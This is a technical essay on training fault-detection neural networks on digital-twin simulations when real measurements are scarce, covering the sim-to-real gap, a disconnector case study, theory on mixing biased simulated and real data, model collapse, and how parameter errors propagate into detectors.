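# Training neural networks on data from digital twins when real measurements are scarce

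## Digital twins, scarce data and the gap between simulation and reality

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular physical system, such as a motor or bridge, that engineers keep up to date with measurements from that system. Much of the early work on twins came from aerospace, where engineers used them to track the condition of airframes and engines. Engineers can also simulate a fault in the twin and record the result, which gives them data already labelled with the correct fault. They can then train a neural network on thousands of these recordings when the real system has supplied few or none. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets so that the function's outputs match known answers. How well this approach works depends on how much the simulated recordings differ from real ones, and on whether those differences affect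 the network's outputs.

A pantograph disconnector is a high-voltage switch whose jointed arms rise to touch an overhead conductor and fold down to leave a visible break in the circuit, so that people can work on it safely. Air-insulated disconnectors each suffer about 0.29 major failures per 100 years, or one in roughly 345 years, so an operator who wants an automatic fault detector has almost nothing to train it on. In *Synthetic Data*, Kahlen, Muhlbeier and colleagues had 61 recordings of the drive motor current from a 245 kV unit, all from healthy operation, so they simulated the faults.

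Reliability is only one reason for such a shortage. *Multivariate Data Augmentation for Predictive Maintenance using Diffusion* (2024) notes that operators also tend to shut down and repair a malfunctioning machine quickly, which cuts the recording short, and that a new machine may not have had time to fail. A low-data regime is a situation with too few real labelled examples to train a network well on them alone.

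### What counts as a digital twin

The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) defines a digital twin as a virtual representation that mimics a system's structure and behaviour, takes in data from the system as it changes, can make predictions, and informs decisions. It treats the two-way exchange between the system and its representation as central, though that exchange may pass through a person who makes the decisions. Several experts told the National Academies committee that the term has no agreed definition.

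A common scheme, which goes back to Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues' *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (2018), distinguishes digital models, shadows and twins only by the direction in which data flow automatically. A digital model has no automatic data flow in either direction. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives the example of a design drawing of a car. A digital shadow receives data automatically from the physical system but sends nothing back, like the mileage and speed on a modern dashboard. A digital twin in the strict sense has automatic flow both ways, so a change in the digital object also changes the physical one. Kritzinger and colleagues sorted the manufacturing literature by this scheme and found few full twins and rather more models and shadows.

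In practice, the term is used more loosely. *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (2026) describes "digital twin" as an umbrella term that now includes shadows and even plain models. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) openly describes building a shadow but still uses the word "twin". *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (Liu and David, 2025) surveys 22 studies that train AI systems with twins, and classes 19 as digital twins, two as shadows and one as a model. But nine of the 22 never update their simulator, including seven of the 19 classed as twins. The survey had already excluded papers in which the twin was missing or unclear, so usage in the wider literature is probably looser still.

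A digital shadow can generate training data as well as a full twin can, because the data flow from the model back to the machine hardly matters for this purpose. The flow from the machine to the model does matter, because bearings wear and springs slacken, and a simulator fitted only once describes the machine as it was at that time. Kahlen and colleagues fitted the disconnector simulator once, to stored recordings, which makes it a digital model in the strict sense.

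Twins also differ in how they model behaviour. A physics-based twin computes it from physical laws with adjustable parameters such as stiffness, friction or electrical resistance. Xia, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Directional Digital Twin Prototype Anchoring*, built one for a 2.2 kW electric motor by dividing its cross-section into small triangles and solving the magnetic field equations on them. (They call it a digital twin, though none of the four stages of their method feeds measurements back into the motor model.) A data-driven twin learns behaviour from recorded data. The 2025 survey by Liu and David includes one for a wireless network, in which a neural network estimates the full set of signal strengths from a partial set of readings. Mixed twins combine the two approaches, usually by training a network to learn what the equations leave out. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026),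 in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, describe a drone simulator in which a standard propeller model calculates most of the aerodynamic forces and a neural network predicts the rest.

A physics-based twin can simulate a failure that nobody has recorded, as long as the failure corresponds to some change in a parameter, whereas a data-driven twin needs recorded examples of the failure. *Toward Digital Twins in 3D IC Packaging* (2026), a review of twins for stacked computer chips, identifies the lack of labelled data on rare failures as a basic barrier for data-driven and mixed twins.

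### From parameters to a working detector

Kahlen and colleagues first fitted an existing electromechanical model of the disconnector separately to different recordings of healthy operation. Each fit gave slightly different values for parameters such as the friction in the motor, and they used the spread of these values to define a bell curve for each parameter.

The next step is to choose which conditions to simulate. For healthy operation, they drew parameter values at random from the bell curves. For a fault, they pushed a parameter far outside its healthy range, 5 to 25 standard deviations out (the standard deviation is the usual measure of a bell curve's width). The seven faults they simulated included more friction in the arm joints, a changed spring constant and a damaged resistor. They ran 2,500 simulations for each fault and 2,500 for healthy operation, which gave them 20,000 recordings.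 Xia and colleagues also changed parameters to simulate faults, choosing the changes to imitate particular physical damage. They cut the conductivity of some rotor bars almost to zero to imitate breakage, lowered the resistance of one winding by 5% to imitate a short circuit, and shifted the rotor sideways by a hundredth of an inch.

A simulator's signal is cleaner than any sensor's, so engineers usually add disturbances such as random noise, delays and rounding. Kahlen and colleagues relied on randomly varied parameters to reproduce the variation in the real recordings that their equations did not cover.

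Someone labelling simulated data has to decide where a fault begins, even though whoever set the parameters knows their values. A slightly stiff joint, for example, is not yet faulty. Kahlen and colleagues tried thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 standard deviations from the healthy average, and the choice mattered a good deal.

Training then sets the network's weights using labelled examples, called the training set. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, averaged over that set, and the training procedure changes the weights in small steps to reduce it. A low loss on the training set proves little, because a large enough network can memorize the examples. Engineers therefore look at the generalization error, the average error on new examples not used in training. They estimate it by holding back some examples and testing the network on those. For the disconnector, the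 inputs were 51 features of each current curve, such as the height and timing of its peaks, and 80% of the examples were used for training and 20% for checking.

Held-out examples give a fair estimate of how well a network will perform in use only if later examples come from the same source as the training set. A distribution shift occurs when they come from a different source, so that some kinds of input become more common or the same input calls for a different answer. This always happens when a network trained on twin data is used on a real machine. The shift begins to cost money at deployment, when the network receives live signals and its output starts to trigger inspections.

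### Where the simulated data go wrong

*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) defines the sim-to-real gap as a mismatch between a simulation's output and real observations, which then passes into any network trained on that output. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the difference between the simulated and real worlds from the difference in how well a network performs in each. These two differences need not be proportional. A network that ignores the part of the signal that the simulator gets wrong loses no performance, and Aljalbout and colleagues argue that successful transfer does not require an exact replica. But even a small flaw in the simulated physics can cause a control program to fail in the real world if it learned to exploit that flaw in training.

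A parametric error is a wrong parameter value in a simulator whose equations may be right. Such errors can arise because parameters like friction and inertia are hard to measure, and some change as the equipment ages. A robot trained in simulation with an arm lighter than its real one may undershoot its target. Calibration, which adjusts parameters until the simulator's output matches measurements, can in principle remove the error. Until then, the harm depends on how sensitive the simulated data are to that parameter.

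Adjustments of that sort do not repair a model-form error, where the equations omit some of the physics or get it wrong. In the disconnector, for example, the real motor current has a distinct peak between about 5 and 11 seconds into the movement, while the arms travel upward. The simulated current has no distinct peak there, even though Kahlen and colleagues had fitted the model to the recordings. They extracted the timing of that peak as one of their features, and at the upper end of its range the simulated values were off by 32%. Missing physics can also distort the parameters, since a fitting procedure may give friction or resistance a false value to compensate for an effect the equations omit.

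A twin may compute a machine's motion correctly and still get the sensor's measurements wrong. For lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, Aljalbout and colleagues list the spread of the beam and differences in how materials reflect light among the effects that are hard to simulate. Many simulators also add random errors of one fixed size, whereas the errors of a real depth camera grow with range and leave holes at the edges of objects. Liu and David doubt that injected noise captures what happens in real operation.

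The remaining source of the gap is conditions that the twin never generated, which would be a problem even with perfect physics and perfect sensors. Kahlen and colleagues say that their method covers only faults they can tie to a model parameter, and leaves out drastic ones that change the behaviour of the equipment altogether. Ice on the arms, which had caused a major malfunction in the past, was not among their seven simulated faults. The twin may also miss the effects of warm weather, because they made all 61 healthy recordings at temperatures between 4 and 8.8 °C and used them to set the "healthy" range of every parameter. If summer heat thins grease or expands metal enough to shift the current curve, the network could classify a healthy switch as faulty.

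In practice these errors occur together, and one can seldom tell from a mismatch between two curves which error caused it. Xia and colleagues compared simulated and measured motor currents, using 40 pairs for each condition, and found median correlations between 0.973 and 0.994, where 1 would mean identical shapes. The match was worst for the short-circuited winding. They attributed the differences to modelling inaccuracies and measurement noise. Despite the high correlations, they concluded that the twin data could give a network useful prior knowledge but could not directly replace measurements. That seems right, because the signs of a fault may occupy a very small part of a waveform, and a correlation over the whole waveform mostly measures the rest.

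### Three uses of twin data, and a test that misses the gap

The boldest use is to train on twin data alone and put the network straight to work on the real system, which researchers call zero-shot transfer. Kahlen and colleagues did this, although "alone" needs a qualification: real healthy recordings went into fitting the simulator and into choosing among the finished networks. An engineer who has a few labelled real examples can instead train on twin data first and then continue training on the real ones. This is fine-tuning, and Xia and colleagues use a relative of it, in which the network practises on many small diagnosis tasks in the twin so that a handful of labelled measurements will suffice to adapt it to the real motor. Or the engineer can mix simulated and real examples in one training set. Liu and David mention a case in which researchers added images from a driving simulator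 to a small collection of street photographs and improved the detection of objects such as fire hydrants on real test images. (The simulator was a general one, so no twin of a particular street.)

Whichever route they take, engineers have to test the result, and the test that costs least is on twin data held back from training. It cannot detect the gap. For any network,

error on real data = error on twin data + (error on real data − error on twin data).

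The bracketed term is the gap in performance. Held-out twin examples can be used to estimate the term before it, but they provide no information about the gap, because any error in the twin affects the training and test examples in the same way.

The disconnector networks are an extreme example of this. Kahlen and colleagues scored them from 0 to 1 on simulated data, weighting correct answers on healthy cases twenty times as heavily as those on faults. With the fault threshold at 5 standard deviations, the best network on simulated data scored 0.999 there but 0 on the real recordings, classifying all 61 healthy recordings as faulty. With the threshold at 10 standard deviations, the best network on simulated data scored 0.998 and classified all 61 correctly. Nobody could have identified the working detector from the simulated scores, which slightly favoured the one that failed.

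Healthy recordings alone can't show whether a network detects faults, since a network that never reports one would classify them all correctly. Kahlen and colleagues hung weights of 4.5 to 22.6 kg on the arms, to imitate ice or corroded joints, and made seven more recordings. Among the networks with the line at 15 standard deviations, the one with the highest simulated score classified all seven as healthy. Another flagged every recording with 18.1 kg or more, and a third flagged every recording with 13.6 kg or more. These last two results are encouraging because none of the networks had trained on this fault, but seven recordings are few, and the researchers singled out these two networks after seeing how they responded to the weights.

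Such tests have no standard substitute. Liu and David note that there is no common benchmark for judging whether simulated data are representative, and that simulated and real data can have similar summary statistics even when their individual points are distributed quite differently.

Several kinds of evidence are available on training with twin data, and they are useful for different questions. A theorem can give conditions under which a network trained on a twin must work on the real system, but often nobody can check whether a given machine meets them. Experiments that put deliberate errors into a twin show how performance falls as the error grows, but many use a second simulator in place of reality and so miss whatever both simulators leave out. Learning curves, which plot error against the number of training examples, show roughly how many simulated samples can replace a real one, but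 only for one task and one twin. Measuring the gap between simulation and reality requires tests on real scenes and test rigs, even though the faults on a rig are mostly ones that somebody machined or imitated with weights. Commercial operation provides faults that developed naturally over years, but usually no comparison network trained another way, so it is hard to tell how much the twin contributed to the result. Comparisons of correction methods can rank the remedies for an imperfect twin, provided that each method had the same real data.

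## When twin data can replace measurements: what theory says

Real measurements are noisy but correct on average. An engineer can generate enough twin data to average the noise away, but the twin differs slightly from the real machine. Which source makes better training data depends on the number of real measurements. In a simple case, a short calculation gives the number above which real measurements are better.

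### The crossover

Suppose a model has d unknown parameters, and each real measurement gives a noisy reading of all of them, with noise of variance s² on each. Averaging m measurements with independent errors divides the noise variance by m, so the expected squared error is s²/m for each parameter and s²d/m in total. Statisticians call this total the excess error because it adds to the noise in the next reading, which training cannot remove.

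With unlimited twin data the noise averages out completely, but the engineer ends up with the parameters that fit the twin, not those that fit the machine. The excess error is then b², the squared distance between the two sets of parameters, and it stays there however many examples the twin generates. The quantity b is the twin's bias. Twin data are the better choice while b² is smaller than s²d/m, which is to say while

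m < s²d / b².

If d = 20, s = 1 and b = 0.5, the crossover is at 20/0.25 = 80 measurements. With 40 measurements, the error is 0.5 from real data and 0.25 from twin data. Because the bias is squared, a twin with half the bias would give a lower error than real data up to 320 measurements.

Twin data and real measurements can be combined. In *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024) analysed a weighted mix that gives surrogate data (here, twin data) weight α and real data weight 1 − α. With unlimited twin data, the error is α²b² + (1 − α)²s²d/m. The best α is the real-only error divided by the sum of the real-only and twin-only errors. With 40 measurements, that is 0.5/0.75, or two thirds, and the error falls to about 0.17.

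| Real measurements | Error, real data only | Error, twin data only | Error, best mix | Weight on twin data in best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 80 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 160 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 320 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The best mix has the lowest error in every row, even the last, where twin data alone are four times worse than real data alone. In this problem, it beats real data alone however wrong the twin is. Jain and colleagues trace this surprising result to Stein's paradox, a classical result in statistics. When there are at least three numbers to estimate, pulling their averages towards any fixed point by the right amount lowers the total error. For a bad twin, the right amount is close to zero, so the gain is too.

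Putting everything into one training set, with each example counting equally, is riskier. If the engineer with 80 measurements adds 80 twin examples, the error drops from 0.25 to 0.19, but adding more raises it back towards 0.25 as the twin examples come to dominate the training set. Jain and colleagues also saw this outside the toy problem, when they trained networks to judge whether IMDB film reviews were positive and added reviews from other websites to the training data. Unweighted training could get worse as they added more of these reviews, whereas training with the best weight kept improving. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) derives a rule that one should use as much synthetic data as possible if the discrepancy between the sources is smaller than the error due to scarce real data, and none otherwise. But that rule comes from minimizing an upper limit on the error, and in the example with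 80 measurements the exact error is lowest at an intermediate amount.

Fine-tuning avoids the swamping in another way. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, studied a linear model trained in small corrective steps, one example at a time. When they mixed the two sources and let the total amount of data grow with a fixed synthetic share p, the error never fell below about p²b². Training on the synthetic examples first and the real ones afterwards removed this floor, because all the later steps pull towards the real parameters. The synthetic stage helps only by supplying a better starting point. In their model, pretraining helps exactly when the error left over from the pretrained start, after all the real-data steps, is smaller than the error left over from the untrained start. It therefore helps most with parameters that the few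 real examples cannot correct. However, the floor disappears only as the number of real examples grows, so the result gives little assurance when there are only 40. Their synthetic examples also had realistic inputs with biased labels, while a twin usually gets the inputs somewhat wrong as well.

The formula s²d/m is an approximation when the inputs vary at random, as they do in ordinary regression. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) gives s²d/(m − d − 1) for inputs that follow a bell curve, and shows that no other distribution of inputs gives a much lower error. With 20 parameters and 40 measurements, this raises the real-data error from 0.5 to 1.05 and moves the crossover from 80 to 101 measurements. The simple formula therefore understates the twin's advantage when data are scarcest. Neural networks have no comparable formula, and the number of weights is a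 poor substitute for d, since networks with more weights than training examples often generalize well. For a network, I would use these formulas only as a guide to what moves the crossover, not to calculate its value.

### A bias that few measurements can pin down

In practice b is unknown, and Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training* that only real data can show whether a simulator's data help.

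The twin is most useful when real measurements are few, which is also when its bias, b, is hardest to estimate. In the example with 40 measurements, the squared distance between the twin's parameters and the measured averages is b² + 0.5 on average, because noise in the averages adds to the distance. Subtracting 0.5 gives an estimate of b², but this estimate has a standard deviation of 0.22, while the true value is 0.25.

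A wrong guess about b can make the error larger than if the twin data were left out. If the engineer believes that b is 0.5 and gives the twin data two thirds of the weight, but b is really 1.5, the error is 1.06, twice what the 40 measurements would have given alone. Jain and colleagues avoid guessing by holding back some real examples and choosing the weight that does best on them. This works, but it leaves less real data for training.

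### A bound for classifiers in general

These calculations need a model simple enough to solve exactly. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit that holds for any classifier that gives yes-or-no answers, including a neural network. Applied to a twin, it is

real error ≤ simulated error + ½ × divergence + λ.

The simulated error is the share of twin examples that the network gets wrong.

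The divergence compares simulated and real inputs without using their labels. Two networks of the same design but with different weights can disagree at one rate on simulated inputs and at another on real ones. Half the divergence is the largest difference between these two rates that any such pair can produce. Differences between the twin and the machine therefore do not count if they cannot change the output of any network of this design.

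The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint model, which is the smallest total of simulated and real error that a single network can achieve. It is large when the same input has different correct answers in the twin and on the real machine. For example, a twin of the disconnector could reproduce every current curve perfectly, making the divergence zero, but still label a joint as faulty at 5 standard deviations when the maintenance staff would only act at 10. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the same point in general terms.

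The proof takes three steps. A network's real error is at most the best joint model's real error plus the rate at which the two models disagree on real inputs. Replacing real inputs with simulated ones changes that rate by at most half the divergence. On simulated inputs, the disagreement rate is at most the sum of the two models' simulated errors. Combining these steps gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the joint model's real and simulated errors.

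The bound's numerical value is rarely useful. Estimating λ takes labelled real data, and as Ben-David and colleagues note, anyone with enough of it would not need data from another source. The divergence is hard to compute, although training a classifier to tell simulated inputs from real ones gives a lower limit on it. For the disconnector, the missing current peak might well let such a classifier separate the two perfectly. Half the divergence would then be 1, and the bound would only limit the network's error rate to at most 100%, even though one of the disconnector networks got all 61 healthy recordings right.

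Estimating the divergence from a finite sample adds another term to the error bound. Ben-David and colleagues tested their ideas on product reviews, using simple classifiers with 1,600 word features and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each type of product. For a sample of that size, the extra term is about 9, which is too large for the bound to be informative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews.

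The bound is more useful as a guide to what matters. In the review experiments, training on a more distant type of product gave a higher error, and the weighting that minimized an approximate version of the bound also gave a low error in practice. The bound also has a crossover, at d/A² labelled real examples, beyond which it is lowest when the other source is ignored altogether. Here d measures the flexibility of the classifier and A is the total discrepancy between the sources, and the expression has the same form as s²d/b². For values close to those in the experiments, the crossover came to 3,130 examples. In the exact calculation, a correctly weighted twin always helps a little, but the gain beyond the crossover is small.

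### Twins fitted to the same measurements

So far the twin's bias has been independent of the m measurements, but a data-driven twin may have learned everything from them. If we fit a bell curve to 40 readings and draw a million new readings from it, the average of the million will almost exactly match the average of the original 40, so it will be about as far from the true value. But an error bar calculated from the million readings would suggest near certainty.

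If measurements alone determine a twin, the data it generates cannot contain more information about the system than those measurements do. This follows from the data-processing inequality, because the twin depends on the system only through the measurements, and the generated data depend only on the twin. Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, apply the inequality to Fisher information, which limits how precise an unbiased estimate can be. They show that generated samples, however many there are, carry at most the Fisher information of the data used to fit the generator. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves the same limit and warns of problems when generated data are added to the same real data used to fit the generator.

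Generated data can still improve an estimate. Huang and colleagues fitted a generative model to 0.1 nanoseconds of a detailed molecular simulation, which stood in for the real system. Statistics computed from the generated data were as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.5 nanoseconds of the original simulation, but generating more data brought no further improvement. This gain is consistent with the limit on precision because that limit applies to unbiased estimates, and a fitted generator is biased. The generator smooths out irregularities in its training data, which helps where they are mostly noise. Generating more samples reduces random sampling error, but not the generator's bias or the errors it inherited from its small training set.

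A data-driven twin can therefore help through built-in assumptions, such as smoothness, if they are true of the machine. It can also add new information from similar systems, such as a hundred other pumps of the same model, though Huang and colleagues warn that a generator can produce wrong data with high confidence for a system unlike those it learned from. Finally, it can recombine recorded conditions. Given records of a pump at high load in winter and at low load in summer, a twin can generate data for high load in summer. The result is reliable if load and temperature act more or less independently, an assumption that these records cannot test. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) similarly concludes that synthetic data in general help only when something from outside, such as a checker or a working environment, enters the process.

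### Training repeatedly on generated data

Models get worse when each one learns from the output of the last, a decline researchers call model collapse. The usual estimate of a variance from n readings averages (n − 1)/n of the true value. If someone fits a bell curve to 40 readings, draws 40 new ones from it and repeats the process, the expected variance after 100 rounds is therefore about 8% of the original. The average also wanders, since each round adds sampling error. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two further errors that build up in the same way: the model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may fail to find the best version of the model.

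The decline depends heavily on whether the old data are kept. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that in linear regression the test error grows without limit if each round's data replace the previous round's, and that keeping all the data almost surely prevents this. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies the bell-curve case with all data kept. Even if every later example is generated, the expected squared error of the estimated average never exceeds twice the error from the original real data. If any fixed share of each new batch is real, the estimates converge on the truth, although very slowly when the share is small.

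Experiments with more complex generators suggest that a small share of real data may not be enough. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the generated data spread out over successive rounds with 10% fresh real data and stayed stable with 90%. Each round used only fresh data and the current model's output, whereas the bell-curve proof relies on a growing stock of old data.

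Rare cases are especially vulnerable when a generator is retrained partly on generated data, which matters when simulating faults. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained a generator of clothing pictures for six rounds on a mix of real and generated images. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, the rare class, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. A data-driven twin retrained this way could keep producing the right number of "fault" recordings while the characteristic ones disappeared.

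None of this applies to a physics-based twin that generates one training set for a detector, because the detector's output never goes back into the equations. The danger does exist for a data-driven twin if generated or estimated values enter the maintenance records and the next update uses them as measurements. The error floor that Li and Zou found for mixed data is called "strong model collapse", but it comes from bias and involves no repetition.

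### What physics adds

The equations of a physics-based twin come from outside the m measurements, so the data-processing inequality does not limit the twin to the information in those measurements. The size of this benefit can be calculated in the same way as the crossover. Suppose the twin has k adjustable parameters and its output is linear in them. Calibration then estimates k numbers instead of d, and the error is s²k/m plus any squared model-form error that remains at the best parameter values.

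With three twin parameters, 40 measurements and exact laws, the error is 0.075, compared with 0.5 for a model fitted to the measurements without the physics. If the laws add a squared error of 0.25, the twin's total error rises to 0.325, and the model without the physics matches the calibrated twin once there are 68 measurements. There is therefore a strong case for using the twin when engineers trust the laws and only a few parameters are unknown.

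They also need easy-to-obtain measurements that determine those parameters. These can differ from the measurements that the network lacks. For example, a meter reading can give a winding's resistance, and healthy recordings can give the usual friction in a joint, as they did for the disconnector. This fails if the measurements cannot distinguish the parameters, for instance because more friction and more resistance change the healthy curve in the same way.

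In *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) proved a related result for controllers of linear systems with noisy sensors. They assume that the real system matches one unknown member of a known family of simulators, and they choose the controller with the best worst-case result across the family. Its shortfall from optimal performance on the real system grows at most in proportion to √(δH), up to logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps in the task and δ measures the complexity of the family. If the family is simple because little about the real system is unknown, the shortfall stays small without any real training data.

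In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the case where no parameter values make the simulator match reality. They show that transferring the best simulated controller directly cannot efficiently bring the error below a level set by the mismatch. The simulator can still help decide which real data to collect, because touching an object in informative ways takes less precision than completing the task. When they tested this on a robot arm that had to push a puck, direct transfer failed in all six real trials. The robot succeeded in all six when they used the simulator to learn how to explore, then learned the task from the real data this produced.

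## How an error in the twin's parameters reaches the data and the network

The bias b often starts as a wrong parameter value, and a short calculation can follow such an error from the twin's equations to the detector's alarms. Write the twin as

y = g(x, θ) + noise,

where x stands for the conditions being simulated, such as load and faults, θ is the list of parameters, g is the twin's calculation and y is the list of readings. Suppose the equations are right and the true parameters are θ, but the twin runs with θ + Δ. If Δ is small, the simulated readings shift by

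g(x, θ + Δ) − g(x, θ) ≈ JΔ.

Each entry of the sensitivity matrix J gives the change in one reading per unit change in one parameter. Engineers can estimate J by changing the parameters slightly, one at a time, and rerunning the twin after each change. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it assumes that every reading changes linearly with the parameters.

The simplest useful example is a mass on a spring. (*Digital twin, physics-based model, and machine learning applied to damage detection* (Ritto and Rochinha, 2020) describes a twin of a simulated bar built from six of them.) After a push, the mass oscillates at its natural frequency, f = √(k/m)/(2π), where k is the stiffness and m the mass. Because of the square root, 1% more stiffness raises the frequency by about half a percent, and 1% more mass lowers it by about the same amount. With changes measured in percent, J = (½, −½).

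Engineers seldom know Δ, but they may know how large it is likely to be. If Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the parameter errors, the covariance of the shift in the readings is JΣJᵀ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. For the spring, this gives

variance of frequency = ¼ × (variance of k + variance of m − 2 × covariance of k and m),

with everything in percentages. If the stiffness is uncertain by 3% and the mass by 1%, and the two errors are independent, the frequency is uncertain by ½√(9 + 1), or 1.6%. Nine tenths of that variance comes from the stiffness, so weighing the mass more carefully would hardly help.

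When the responses are too curved for this formula, engineers can draw many sets of parameter values from their probability distribution and run the twin on each. Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, call this forward uncertainty quantification. One run of a detailed simulator can take hours or days, so engineers often fit a fast statistical approximation to a limited number of runs and use it in place of the simulator.

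It is easy to mistake JΣJᵀ for scatter among the simulated readings. The real machine has one stiffness and the twin has one stiffness, so the difference between them is the same in every example. If an engineer averages N simulated readings with noise variance s², the expected squared error is

(JΔ)² + s²/N.

The first term corresponds to b² in the crossover calculation, and more twin data do not reduce it.

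### A 5% error in stiffness

Suppose the twin's healthy frequency is 100 Hz. A fault that removes 10% of the stiffness lowers it by 5.1%, to 94.9 Hz. A network trained on equal numbers of healthy and faulty examples will learn to raise the alarm below about 97.4 Hz, the midpoint. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 Hz, tests on held-out twin data will show about one false alarm in seven million healthy readings.

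If the real healthy stiffness is 5% below the twin's, the healthy machine oscillates at 97.5 Hz, which is 2.5% lower than the twin and less than 0.04 Hz above the threshold. Noise alone pushes about 47% of healthy readings below the threshold. If the real stiffness is instead 5% above the twin's, these false alarms disappear, but a 10% loss of stiffness lowers the frequency only to 97.2 Hz, and the detector misses about a third of the faults.

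With several readings, the effect of a parameter error depends on how the network combines them. Suppose the network computes a weighted sum, wᵀy, and compares it with a threshold. The parameter error shifts the sum by wᵀJΔ. This shift can be zero even when individual readings are far off, if those readings have zero weight or their shifts cancel in the sum. But training at a single parameter value does not favor such weights, because the only uncertainty in the training data is the noise. The network will give the most weight to readings that have little noise and respond strongly to the fault, and these may also be the readings most sensitive to a wrong parameter.

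### The price of randomizing

Parameter randomization gives each simulated machine its own stiffness, so that the network has to find a rule that works across the whole range. Suppose the stiffness can lie anywhere within a fraction r of the best guess, and a fault removes a fraction q of it. The softest healthy machine then has a relative stiffness of 1 − r, and the stiffest faulty one has (1 − q)(1 + r). The faulty machines all stay below the healthy ones only if

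q > 2r/(1 + r).

| Range of stiffness | Healthy frequencies (Hz) | Frequencies after a 10% loss (Hz) | Smallest loss that stays separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2.5% | 98.7 to 101.2 | 93.7 to 96.0 | 4.9% |
| ±5% | 97.5 to 102.5 | 92.5 to 97.2 | 9.5% |
| ±10% | 94.9 to 104.9 | 90.0 to 99.5 | 18.2% |
| ±20% | 89.4 to 109.5 | 84.9 to 103.9 | 33.3% |

When the stiffness is randomized by ±5%, the gap between the two classes is about a quarter of a hertz, which is less than the measurement noise. At ±10%, they overlap between 94.9 and 99.5 Hz. Even without noise, a threshold in the middle of the overlap would raise a false alarm on 22% of the healthy machines and miss 25% of the faulty ones. A larger network would do no better, because a reading of 97 Hz can come from either kind of machine. The engineer has only one real machine, and if its stiffness is close to the best guess, randomizing has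 made the detector less sensitive without any benefit.

The loss is smaller if other readings are available. For bell-curve noise with covariance R, the best weights for a weighted sum are proportional to

(R + JΣJᵀ)⁻¹d,

where d is the change in the readings that the fault causes. Randomizing adds the term JΣJᵀ to the scatter in the training data, and the network responds by putting less weight on combinations of readings that the uncertain parameters disturb. The spring has just one reading, so it offers nothing to fall back on. But if someone records its frequency at installation, the network can use the ratio of the present frequency to the original one, which falls by 5.1% after a 10% stiffness loss whatever the stiffness was to begin with. With a single installation reading, as noisy as the later ones, about one healthy reading in 7,000 would fall below a threshold halfway.

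Particle physicists face the same choice, since they train networks on simulated collisions and then apply them to real ones. In *Uncertainty Aware Learning for High Energy Physics*, Ghosh, Nachman and Whiteson (2021) first studied this choice on a toy problem with two clusters of points, signal and background, on opposite sides of a circle. An uncertain angle, z, sets the direction of the line between the clusters. A classifier built for an angle of 45° scored a random signal point higher than a random background point 97.8% of the time on data generated at that angle, but only 92.4% of the time when the true angle was 90°.

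They also trained one classifier on a mixture of 21 angles between 0 and 90°. It learned an average response, performed somewhat worse than the fixed classifier when the fixed classifier's angle was right, and still separated signal from background much less well at 90°. Another approach trains the classifier against a second network that tries to infer the angle from the classifier's output, which pushes the output toward independence from the angle. In the toy problem, complete independence would have left the classifier unable to tell signal from background. A classifier that received z as an extra input performed best, keeping its score of 0.978 at both angles when given the correct value. The ranking was similar on simulated Higgs boson decays with an uncertain energy scale, although the gaps were smaller when the assumed scale was right.

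Small errors also affect the toy problem less than the spring. The separation between the toy problem's clusters, as measured by the fixed classifier, falls with the cosine of the error in z, so an error of 10° would only lower the score from 0.978 to 0.977. In the spring problem, a stiffness error moves both classes directly towards or past the threshold.

*A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) also describes giving the network the uncertain parameter as typically the best approach, and notes that making the output insensitive to it usually reduces performance. But giving the network the parameter requires someone to supply its value when the network is in use. Ghosh and colleagues fitted z together with the quantity they wanted to measure, using all the recorded collisions, which a maintenance engineer with one reading and one unknown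 stiffness cannot do. *A guide for deploying Deep Learning in LHC searches* (2019) warns that making a network insensitive to a single parameter protects it only from the variations which that parameter describes.

### Errors that cancel on a healthy machine

A twin can also give the right readings with the wrong parameters. If k and m are both 10% too high, the errors cancel in k/m and the twin's healthy frequency is still 100 Hz, so measuring the healthy machine's frequency won't reveal the mistake, however precise the measurement.

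The error in the twin's mass affects the data when the machine's mass changes. Suppose ice weighing 10% of the true mass settles on the machine. The real frequency falls by 4.7%, to 95.3 Hz. In the twin, it falls by only 4.3%, to 95.7 Hz, because the twin overestimates the machine's mass and the same ice is a smaller share of it. A network trained on this twin to estimate the weight of the ice would overestimate it by a tenth. Yet the twin is exactly right for a fault that removes 10% of the stiffness, which lowers both frequencies by 5.1%. An engineer who had checked the twin only against the stiffness fault could easily trust it too much for ice.

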